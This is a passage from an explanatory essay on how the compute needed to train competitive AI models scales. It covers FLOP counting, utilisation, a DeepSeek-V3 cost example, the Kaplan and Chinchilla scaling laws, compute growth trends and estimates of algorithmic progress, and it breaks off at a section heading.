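# How the compute needed to train competitive AI models scales with hardware and architecture

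## How training compute, hardware and capability are measured

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Developers of large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to perform these operations. The expense limits who can build a leading model. It depends on the number of operations, the speed and price of the chips, and how much capability a developer's methods get from each operation.

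Researchers draw on the same few measurements but disagree about what matters most for capability. Some hold that capability mainly follows the amount of compute. Others stress steady improvement in methods, which lets later teams match an earlier result with less compute. Some think better methods help mainly in very large training runs, and others think a different kind of system could need far less compute.

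### Counting operations

A neural network uses a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. Each multiplication or addition is one floating-point operation, or FLOP. For a language model, the input is text split into words or pieces of words, called tokens. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, the model learns to predict each token from the ones before it.

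The usual estimate of training compute is

C = 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from the way a network learns. Take a single layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, and so a million parameters, one for each pair. To process one token, the layer multiplies each input by a parameter and adds the product to a running sum. That makes two operations per parameter, or two million in all. Training then works backward through the network to find out how each parameter should change. As the derivation in *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models of satellite data, sets out, this costs two operations per parameter to carry the error signal back to the layer's inputs, and two more to compute the correction to the parameters themselves. Two forward and four backward make six.

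A mixture-of-experts network contains many parallel blocks, called "experts", and sends each token through only a few of them. For such a model, N is the number of active parameters, meaning those that process a given token.

The rule is an approximation that leaves out, mainly, part of the computation for attention, the step in which the model compares each token with earlier ones. This computation grows with the length of the text. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) accounts for it by adding 12LHQT operations per token, where L is the number of layers, H the number of attention heads in each layer, Q the size of a head and T the length of the text in tokens. This term can be small. It was about 2% of the total in the main training run documented in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). According to *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of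 training emissions, the true factor typically lies between 5 and 8. An error of that size would make a comparison of two similar runs unreliable, but it matters little when one run uses a hundred times as much compute as the other.

Compute for reinforcement learning is counted differently from compute for pretraining. Reinforcement learning is a form of post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant or agent. The model writes many answers, and training makes the better ones more likely. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts one forward pass to generate an answer, another in which a reference copy of the model evaluates it, and an ordinary training step. Together these take ten operations per parameter for each generated token, compared with six per token in pretraining.

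Older papers often state compute in petaflop-days. One petaflop-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP (*How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, 2026).

### Peak speed, utilisation and chip-hours

A chip's peak speed is the number of operations per second it could perform if it were never idle. NVIDIA's A100 has a peak of 312 trillion FLOP per second, and its successor, the H100, has a peak of 989 trillion. The power-limited version of the newer B300 used in the Beam run reaches 2,250 trillion. These figures are for 16-bit numbers. Chips process numbers stored in fewer bits faster, so a peak speed is hard to interpret without the number format.

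Training runs fall well short of peak speed because chips wait for data from memory and from one another. Model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) is the share of peak speed that a run turns into useful operations. It equals the number of tokens processed per second times the operations each token requires, divided by the peak speed (*Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation*, 2026). Operations that a chip repeats only to save memory do not count as useful.

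The Beam run reached 21% utilisation at a steady pace, or 18% with its slow restarts included. On a B300, 21% of peak is about 470 trillion operations per second, more than an H100 delivers at 40%. Utilisation measures how well a run uses its chips, so a buyer who wants to know how fast training will go has to multiply it by the chips' peak.

A simpler unit of hardware use is the chip-hour, which is one chip running for one hour. Multiplying chip-hours by an hourly rental price gives a cost. Chip-hours can also be used to estimate training compute. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) describes estimating the number of operations either from the model's design or from the hardware and training time. Outsiders use whichever method the published facts allow, and when a developer publishes enough for both, they can check one estimate against the other.

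### A worked example: DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, dates from December 2024 and is old by current standards. Its developers published nearly every figure the calculation needs, however, which is rare for a model that was close to the best of its day. According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. So

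C = 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

or about 38,000 petaflop-days. Anyone who put in all 671 billion parameters by mistake would overstate the compute eighteenfold.

Pretraining took 2.664 million chip-hours, or 9.6 × 10^9 chip-seconds, on H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made to comply with regulations. It has slower links between chips but the same 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations per second. Dividing the training compute by the chip-seconds gives about 343 trillion operations per second for each chip, or 35% of the peak.

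A later paper by the company's engineers, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), allows a check on this result. It puts training at about 250 billion operations per token for texts of 4,096 tokens, compared with 222 billion under the simple rule. It also reports that 2,048 chips processed 272.8 billion tokens a day, or roughly 1,540 tokens per chip per second. Multiplying the two gives 385 trillion operations per second per chip, which the paper reports as a utilisation of 38.9%. Its second figure, 43.7%, also counts attention between each token and later ones, which the model does not use. The same run therefore has a utilisation of 35%, 39% or 44%, depending on how operations are counted. All three percentages are relative to the chip's 16-bit peak, although DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, for which the chip is nominally about twice as fast.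 For these reasons, comparisons of utilisation between companies deserve some suspicion. At 272.8 billion tokens a day, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days, which on 2,048 chips matches the published number of chip-hours to within a fraction of a percent.

The last step is the price. DeepSeek assumed a rent of $2 per chip-hour.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
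| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

This is the source of the widely repeated figure of $5.6 million. At the $2 rate, pretraining costs about $1.60 per 10^18 operations. The $2 is an assumed rental price, not a price DeepSeek reports paying, and the $5.6 million excludes earlier research and trial runs.

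### Loss, perplexity and bits per byte

Loss, the most direct measure of what pretraining achieves, shows how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, describes computing it by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging the results over the text. If a model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, and the loss is their average, 1.39.

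Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so it expresses the same quantity on another scale. Many researchers therefore call the loss "log-perplexity". In the example, the perplexity is 4, so the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

Loss per token isn't directly comparable between models that split text into tokens differently, because a model with longer tokens has more to predict at each step. Bits per byte corrects for this. It is calculated by dividing the loss by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, to convert it into bits, and then by the average number of bytes per token. A model with a loss of 2.0 and tokens averaging four bytes scores 0.72 bits per byte. One with a loss of 2.3 and tokens averaging five bytes scores 0.66, so it is the better predictor despite its higher loss.

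Bits per byte also measures how far a model could compress text, because a good predictor of text can serve as a good compressor. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) puts this equivalence at the centre of its account of modern AI. At 0.72 bits per byte, a one-million-byte file would shrink to about 90,000 bytes.

Even scores in bits per byte are comparable only on the same text, which should be text that the models did not train on. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the log-perplexity of 13 of the company's models on one fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, used these data and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. The second rate lowers perplexity by about 14% a year.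 *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a commentary by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz in Don't Worry About the Vase, mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for OpenAI's change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and notes that OpenAI admits the sample is small.

### What a capability index adds

Loss describes only the pretrained model. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to solve science problems or write code. Loss can therefore miss large gains in capability. OpenAI's figures show similar losses for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Mowshowitz attributes nearly all the progress between them to post-training and the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

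Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, do register such progress, but each covers a narrow range of difficulty. A weak model scores near zero on a hard benchmark and a strong one scores near 100% on an easy one, and in neither case does the result separate it from its neighbours. A capability index combines many benchmarks into one score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built theirs from 1,324 results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assume that

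score = σ(α(C − D))

where C here stands for the model's capability (and not for compute), D for the benchmark's difficulty, α for how sharply scores rise around that difficulty, and σ for an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A computer then searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known results at once. Two models that never took the same test can still receive comparable scores, provided that other models link their tests.

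In the published fit, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with D = 2 and α = 2, these values predict scores of 31% and 79%. The research institute Epoch AI maintains a continuously updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses a different scale and puts GPT-5 at 150.0. Both scales have an arbitrary zero point, so differences between capability values are meaningful but ratios are not.

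The index assumes that one number can describe a model. Ho and colleagues say that it cannot, noting that Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one involving images. Even so, the index captures progress that loss misses. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov (2026) compared 19 reasoning models whose parameters are public. Among models with equally good pretraining, as measured by loss, later ones gained 6.9 index points a year, about half the pace of the best open models overall. He doubts that this figure applies to the leading companies' closed models.

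### Power laws and compute-equivalent gain

Researchers relate compute to loss by training models of increasing size and fitting a formula to the results. The formula is usually a power law, in which multiplying the compute by a fixed factor always multiplies the loss by another fixed factor. The best-known examples are the Kaplan law of 2020 and the Chinchilla law of 2022.

Suppose the loss is 3.0 at 10^21 FLOP and falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05. Each tenfold increase in compute then multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, so the loss is 2.67 at 10^22 FLOP, 2.38 at 10^23 and 2.12 at 10^24. On ordinary axes these points form a curve that flattens quickly. On logarithmic axes, where each step multiplies the value by ten, they lie on a straight line whose slope is set by the scaling exponent, 0.05. Halving the loss at this exponent takes about a million times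 more compute. Many fitted laws also include an irreducible loss, which is the lowest loss any model can reach on the given data. In that case, only the part of the loss above this minimum follows the straight line.

On a graph of capability against training compute, with compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis, a better method's line lies to the left of an older method's because it reaches each level of capability with less compute. The horizontal distance between the lines gives the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which the new method cuts the compute needed to match the old method's result. A post in Epoch AI's newsletter defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by this gain, so a run of 10^24 FLOP with a gain of 3 has an effective compute of 3 × 10^24 FLOP. This figure is meaningful only relative to the old method used as the reference.

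Small improvements in loss can correspond to large gains in compute. In the numerical example, the old method would need 2.8 times the compute to match a method that lowers the loss by 5% at every scale. This factor is the same at every scale only because the two lines are parallel. If the new method's line is steeper, the gain grows with compute, so a measurement on small models will understate the gain on large ones.

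### Matching the frontier and reaching a fixed capability

A competitive model is one close to the best available at its date, so the compute needed to train one is different from the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. The top score on Epoch AI's index rose from 150.0 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 158.6 for GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026. A developer trying to match the leading model therefore needed a score 8.6 points higher in March than in August.

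The compute needed to train a frontier model has risen while the compute needed to reach a fixed capability has fallen, so claims that AI is becoming more expensive to train and that it is becoming cheaper can both be right. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, some 150 times the figure for DeepSeek-V3. An Epoch AI newsletter post estimates that the compute needed for a fixed capability has fallen severalfold a year, though it gives its author's view, not the institute's, and stresses that estimates vary enormously. As an illustration, suppose both requirements start at 10^25 FLOP, and that frontier compute grows fivefold a year while the compute for a fixed capability shrinks threefold. After two years, a frontier run takes 2.5 × 10^26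 FLOP, and matching the original capability takes 1.1 × 10^24.

The growth of frontier training runs shows how much compute the leading developers used, which may differ from how much a rival would need. To match a leader, a developer needs comparable effective compute, so it needs fewer chips if its methods are better and more if they are worse. DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that its model performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading models of the time, so the 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP used to pretrain it was enough for a competitive model that month. That figure is closer to an upper limit on the pretraining compute needed to reach the same capability today.

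## The view that capability follows training compute

On the simplest view of AI progress, a developer who wants a more capable model needs more compute, and most other choices are secondary. People who hold this view accept that some designs are better than others, but they expect sensible designs within a broad family to differ only by a modest factor in the compute they need. The most important family is the transformer, the attention-based network behind nearly all large language models.

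### The first scaling laws

The evidence starts with *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017), which reports experiments at the Chinese company Baidu. The researchers trained networks for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition on portions of the same data, roughly doubling the portion each time. For each portion, they searched for the model size that gave the fewest errors on unseen examples. The work took about 50 years of computing time on graphics chips.

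In all four fields, the error fell as a power of the amount of data, once a model had enough data to do better than guessing. The exponents ranged from about 0.07 to 0.35. For language models that predict whole words, the exponent was 0.066, so doubling the data lowered the loss by about 4%.

Better designs lowered the whole curve without making it steeper. Two different networks that read text one word at a time had almost the same exponent. In models that predict single characters, a newer optimiser (the rule that adjusts the parameters during training) lowered the loss by about 5% at every data size, about the same improvement as training on 1.7 times as much data. If this pattern holds generally, researchers can compare designs in small experiments and expect the same ranking in large ones. However, Hestness and colleagues measured error against data, not compute.

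Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) added model size and compute in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained transformers with from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting the parameters that only convert tokens into numbers, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They fitted a power law for each resource, assuming that the other resources were not limiting performance.

| Resource | Scaling exponent | Change in loss when the resource doubles |
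|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | −5.1% |
| Training tokens | 0.095 | −6.4% |
| Compute, spent in the best way | 0.050 | −3.4% |

The scaling law for compute held over eight orders of magnitude. Kaplan and colleagues saw no flattening at the upper end, though they noted that the curve must flatten eventually because text is not perfectly predictable.

Kaplan and colleagues also kept the number of parameters fixed and changed the network's shape. A wide network with 6 layers came within 3% of the loss of a narrower one with 48 layers. At an exponent of 0.050, a 3% difference in loss corresponds to a factor of about 1.8 in compute, so an eightfold change in depth mattered less than doubling the compute. This is good evidence about the proportions of a transformer but little evidence about other kinds of network. The older recurrent networks they also tried fell behind transformers on the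 later parts of a text.

### The Chinchilla law

Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a developer with ten times more compute should make the model about five times larger and train it on only about twice as much text. Many developers then trained very large models on roughly 300 billion tokens each. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) found that these models were much too large for their compute budgets. They attributed the disagreement to the earlier study's training schedules and its many small models.

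Their evidence came from more than 400 training runs, with models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They fitted the results with the formula

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where L is the loss, E is the irreducible loss, and N and D are parameters and training tokens as before. The term A/N^a is the penalty for having a model of limited size, and B/D^b is the penalty for training it on a limited amount of text. The fit supplies all five constants.

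A developer with a compute budget C wants the lowest loss possible under the constraint C = 6ND. Choosing N therefore also fixes D, because D = C/(6N). Substituting this into the formula gives

L = E + A/N^a + B(6N/C)^b

A larger model reduces the first penalty but increases the second, because each extra parameter leaves compute for fewer tokens. At the best size the two effects cancel and the slope of L with respect to N is zero:

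−aA/N^(a+1) + bB(6/C)^b × N^(b−1) = 0

Multiplying by N, and writing 1/D for 6N/C, turns this into

aA/N^a = bB/D^b

At this point, making the model 1% larger would lower the loss by exactly as much as adding 1% more text. Replacing D with C/(6N) once more and solving for N gives

N = G(C/6)^(b/(a+b))

D = (1/G)(C/6)^(a/(a+b))

where G = (aA/bB)^(1/(a+b)). If a and b are about equal, both N and D grow with the square root of compute. A developer with a hundred times more compute should then train a model ten times larger on ten times more text.

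The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published are a poor choice for a numerical example because their fitting procedure stopped too early. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 of the original runs from a graph and refitted the formula, obtaining E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658.

Suppose the budget C is 10^24 FLOP. Since aA is 167.6 and bB is 762.9, their ratio is 0.220, and raising it to the power 1/0.7136 gives G = 0.1196. The exponent for N is 0.3658/0.7136, or 0.5126. Raising C/6, or 1.67 × 10^23, to that power gives about 8.01 × 10^11, and multiplying by G gives an N of about 96 billion parameters. Dividing C by 6N gives D, about 1.74 trillion tokens, or 18 tokens per parameter. The penalty for limited size is 0.073 and the penalty for limited text is 0.069, which brings the loss to 1.960.

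| Compute (FLOP) | Best model size | Best amount of text | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 96 billion parameters | 1.74 trillion tokens | 1.960 |
| 10^25 | 312 billion parameters | 5.3 trillion tokens | 1.912 |
| 10^26 | 1.0 trillion parameters | 16 trillion tokens | 1.880 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the loss above the irreducible minimum. Moderate departures from the best balance of model size and training text raise the loss only slightly. At 10^24 FLOP, a model twice the recommended size, trained on half the recommended text, would have a loss of 1.964. A run with the best proportions would reach that loss with only about 16% less compute.

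Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took as much compute as training Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla answered 67.6% of questions correctly on MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. On BIG-bench, a varied collection of tasks, Chinchilla scored 65.1% and Gopher scored 54.4%.

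This result can support either side. Two models trained with equal compute performed quite differently, so compute alone did not determine capability. But with the corrected constants, a well-proportioned run could have reached Gopher's predicted loss with about half of Gopher's compute. A serious and widespread design mistake had therefore roughly doubled the compute needed, which is a modest increase compared with the growth in compute budgets. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged that the test involved only two large runs, and they also saw signs that the best model size grows more slowly at high compute budgets than their formula implies.

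### The bitter lesson and the growth of training runs

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the best-known historical argument for this view in "The Bitter Lesson", a short 2019 essay. Sutton argued that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision first tried to build human knowledge of the problem into their programs. This helped for a while, but general methods based on search and learning eventually did better because they could use ever cheaper computation. The essay does not estimate how much compute any capability needs. It also advises researchers on which methods to choose, so it does not imply that all general methods are about equally good.

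Forecasting from a scaling law requires knowing how fast compute is growing. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, the compute used to train frontier language models doubles every 5.2 months, or grows fivefold per year, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. The training compute of the five largest models at any time has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020. With a doubling time of 5.2 months, a design that halves the compute requirement is worth about five months of compute growth.

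Part of this growth will probably end soon. Developers have used more and better chips, but they have also trained models for longer. Epoch AI estimates that the length of frontier runs has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. On current trends, developers would reach that limit around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, fivefold growth a year would fall to roughly 3.6-fold.

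An independent calculation gives nearly the same number. *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates that spending grows 2.6-fold a year and operations per dollar 1.35-fold, so compute grows 3.5-fold a year.

Chip production sets a lower ceiling. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, frontier runs can outgrow the total supply of computing power only by taking a larger share of it, which cannot continue indefinitely. Anthropic's and OpenAI's compute has been growing faster than the world total. Epoch AI suggests that within a few years they may hold so much of the world's compute that their growth will depend much more directly on chip production.

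### What a compute slowdown would do

If capability follows compute, slower growth in compute should mean slower progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) calculates how much slower. It measures capability by METR's time horizon, which is the time a human expert would take to do the software tasks that an AI agent completes with 50% success. From 2019 to 2025 the time horizon doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year.

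Their model has two parts. In the first, the time horizon Y depends only on effective compute:

Y = F(A × C)

where C is training compute and A is the multiplier that better algorithms provide. The second part describes where better algorithms come from:

growth rate of A = k × X^λ/A^β

Here X is the compute developers use for experiments, and k is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up when developers experiment more, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve.

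Suppose X grows at a steady rate. If X^λ grew faster than A^β, progress in algorithms would accelerate until A^β caught up, and in the opposite case it would slow down. The growth rate of A therefore settles at λ/β times the growth rate of X. If training and experiments each take a fixed share of a developer's research compute, then

growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of research compute

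where γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Both the time horizon and compute grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which implies that γ was constant over the period. As long as it stays constant, halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of the time horizon.

To check this, Whitfill and colleagues studied Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two model families whose developers used the same methods at several sizes. They used the Chinchilla formula to adjust for models whose ratio of parameters to training data was far from optimal, and estimated γ at about 0.454, which means that ten times more compute would make the time horizon 2.8 times longer. Fivefold yearly growth in training compute would by itself lengthen the horizon about 2.1-fold a year, well short of the 3.3-fold growth METR observed. In their model, the rest comes from better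 algorithms, which are themselves a product of compute.

One forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections, under which the growth of compute slows from about 2028. In this forecast, AI agents reach a time horizon of one month in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the simple trend would suggest. If the agents have to succeed 80% of the time, the delay is seven years.

These dates depend on strong assumptions, the most important being that only compute, and not the number or quality of researchers, limits the improvement of algorithms. Adding human researchers to the model changes little, since halving the growth of compute then reduces the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. The model also assumes that AI cannot speed up algorithmic progress without a matching increase in compute, and Whitfill and colleagues say that their forecast applies only until it does. That may happen soon.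 *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms, with AI contributing to the discoveries, could come as early as 2027.

The assumption of a constant γ is also uncertain. It rests on two model families, and the largest models in them did somewhat worse than a straight line would predict. In a version of the model with diminishing returns to compute, a slowdown delays reaching a one-week time horizon by seven years instead of two.

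### What ten times more compute buys

Under the Chinchilla formula, increasing training compute from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP lowers the loss by only 2.4%. Neither the Chinchilla law nor the Kaplan law predicts what the larger model could do that the smaller one could not, so forecasting capability requires a second relation, from loss or effective compute to performance on tasks. The time horizon is one attempt at such a relation.

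Another attempt compares AI systems with human professionals. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* estimates what a developer could get from ten times more effective compute if its systems already match top human experts. The developer could simultaneously run three times as many copies of the system, run each copy 1.25 times as fast, and improve the quality of each. The gain in quality would be like moving from the 1,000th best person in a profession to the 50th best. A second method, the one preferred overall in the post, puts this gain at about 1.2 standard deviations. Someone one standard deviation above the average is better than 84% of the profession.

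The evidence for this is thin, and the post describes itself as speculative. GPT-4 did about one standard deviation better than GPT-3.5 on exams designed for people, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. The gap was 1.2 standard deviations on the LSAT, the American law school admission test, but only 0.5 on the SAT, which is used for American college admissions. In programming contests, OpenAI's o1 and o3 were each about one standard deviation better than the model before, and OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1. Other comparisons give very different estimates. For example, the correlation between brain size and intelligence in humans would suggest 2 to 6 standard deviations for each tenfold increase. An estimate of about one standard deviation is reasonable for exams and contests within the human range, but little evidence supports it beyond the level of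 the best humans.

### Progress without larger pretraining runs

The main objection to the view is that capability rose quickly in 2024 and 2025, while most developers seem to have increased pretraining compute very little. In May 2025, Redwood Research observed that few companies had released and kept in service a model trained with much more compute than GPT-4, which was then two years old. The two clearest exceptions, Grok 3 and GPT-4.5, did not seem dramatically better than models trained with far less. Redwood Research concluded that algorithms accounted for most of the progress over those two years, and that a new model trained with GPT-4's compute and the latest methods would not be much worse than o3, one of the best models of the time.

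GPT-4o and o3 are another pair of OpenAI models with similar pretraining loss but very different capability. Lorica notes that they scored 127 and 149, respectively, on a capability index. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year. Models without reasoning gained only 6 points a year.

One reply is that developers moved their compute elsewhere. Much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 came from reinforcement learning, which also takes a lot of compute. Redwood Research guessed that o3's reinforcement learning used about as much as GPT-4's pretraining. Epoch AI notes several changes within a few months, all of which use compute: developers relied more on reinforcement learning, models began to write out their reasoning, and models used more compute to answer each question.

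According to a November 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. These totals cover more than training, so they cannot show how much compute went into making the models better. The reply also changes the claim. The Kaplan and Chinchilla laws describe pretraining, so they are not evidence that capability follows the total compute a developer uses for all purposes.

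Another reply is that pretraining still worked but OpenAI had trouble scaling it up. That would explain why the log-perplexity of its models began to fall so much faster in early 2026. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offers the default hypothesis that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and made several larger runs in quick succession. In that case, the loss improved only when compute grew, much as the view predicts. But gw also thinks that OpenAI applied two years of accumulated research at the same time, and the loss curve alone is not enough to separate the two causes.

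Jared Kaplan, who co-led the 2020 study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, also sees ways to raise capability besides larger pretraining runs. He thinks loss predicts well how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in using it to set limits on AI development. As Lorica summarises the argument, a limit on pretraining would encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning, and they could use the time to find better training methods. More reinforcement learning would still take compute, but better methods could raise capability without more compute.

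## The view that better methods steadily cut the compute needed

If better methods can raise capability without more compute, they can also reproduce existing capability with less. Many researchers think this happens so quickly that no level of capability has a lasting compute requirement.

How much better methods matter depends on how fast they cut the compute needed. If the requirement fell threefold a year, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today would take about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP four years from now, or about ten years on a single H100 at 40% utilisation. If it fell tenfold a year, the model would take 10^21 FLOP, or about a month on the same GPU.

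### From AlexNet to language models

In 2020, Hernandez and Brown made an early measurement of how much compute newer designs needed to match AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012. They rebuilt popular open-source models and compared them on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Between 2012 and 2019 the compute needed fell 44-fold, according to *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). That is about 1.7-fold a year, or a halving every 15 months. Because Hernandez and Brown ran the models themselves, they did not have to guess how much compute other people had used. However, their result covers only one task, at a level of accuracy that dated from 2012.

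For language models, Ho and colleagues collected results on more than 400 models from about 200 papers and their own tests. Of these, 231 models, dating from 2012 to 2023, had enough information to use. Each of these had a perplexity score on text from Wikipedia or on Penn Treebank, an older standard collection. Models grew over these years while methods improved, so the analysis has to separate the two effects, which is difficult.

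They started from the Chinchilla formula and replaced the real numbers of parameters and training tokens with effective numbers that grow over time:

N_eff = N × e^(g(Y − Y0))

D_eff = D × e^(h(Y − Y0))

Here Y is a model's publication date and Y0 a reference year, while g and h are the rates at which developers learn to make better use of parameters and data. If h were 0.5, ten billion tokens would be worth as much two years after the reference year as 27 billion were in it. With the effective numbers, the Chinchilla formula becomes

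L = E + (A/N^a) × e^(−ag(Y − Y0)) + (B/D^b) × e^(−bh(Y − Y0))

Each penalty now shrinks both when developers use more parameters or text and when time passes. Since C = 6ND, effective compute is 6 × N_eff × D_eff. It grows at the rate g + h and doubles every

T = ln 2/(g + h)

years. The preferred fit gives a doubling time of 8.4 months, or 0.7 years, which makes g + h about 0.99. Better methods therefore multiplied effective compute by e^0.99, or 2.7, each year. Most people round this to threefold.

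The original 95% confidence interval was about 5 to 14 months, equivalent to 1.8- to 5.3-fold a year. With updated data it widened to 1.5- to 64-fold a year, according to an Epoch AI newsletter post. Ho and colleagues also tried about 90 versions of the formula. Some let the exponents a and b change, so that the gain from better methods would depend on the size of the run, and these fitted the data almost as well. Although methods improved fast, Ho and colleagues attribute even more of the progress up to 2023 to growth in compute.

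Erdil and Besiroglu had earlier applied the same statistical approach to image recognition and found that the compute needed halved every nine months, compared with 15 months in Hernandez and Brown's experiments. The two studies cover different models and levels of accuracy, but a gap this wide within one field suggests that the method substantially affects the estimate.

### A common scale of capability

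Perplexity on Wikipedia text is a poor guide to what a modern assistant can do. For their 2025 study of benchmarks, Ho and colleagues used the scale on which GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. They assumed that

capability = k × ln F + b

where F is training compute, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods. Suppose b rises by Δb in a year, and F1 and F2 are the amounts of compute that give the same capability before and after. Then k × ln F1 + b = k × ln F2 + b + Δb, which gives

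F1/F2 = e^(Δb/k)

Finding k requires models that differ in compute but share methods. Three generations of Meta's Llama models met this condition, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168, so ten times more compute adds about 0.39 to a model's capability. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

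By these figures, better methods and more compute contribute roughly equally to capability. If compute grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, it adds 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.27, to capability each year, and better methods add 0.30.

The sixfold estimate is fragile because it depends heavily on k. The Llama 2 models give a k of 0.20 and a fourfold yearly fall in compute, while the Llama 3.1 models give 0.12 and a twentyfold fall. When k is low, compute accounts for less of the observed progress and methods for more, and each unit of progress from methods equals a larger saving in compute. With statistical error included, the results from the three model families are consistent with anything from no fall to a 50-fold fall a year. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to leave it out.

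They also estimated k across model families. Using every model with a compute estimate, they got a k of 0.22 and a yearly fall of only 2.7-fold. A regression on compute and release date together gave a 20-fold fall. The same capability scores can thus give a yearly fall of about 3-fold or about 20-fold, depending on how the analyst separates the effect of compute from that of time.

### Catching up with the frontier

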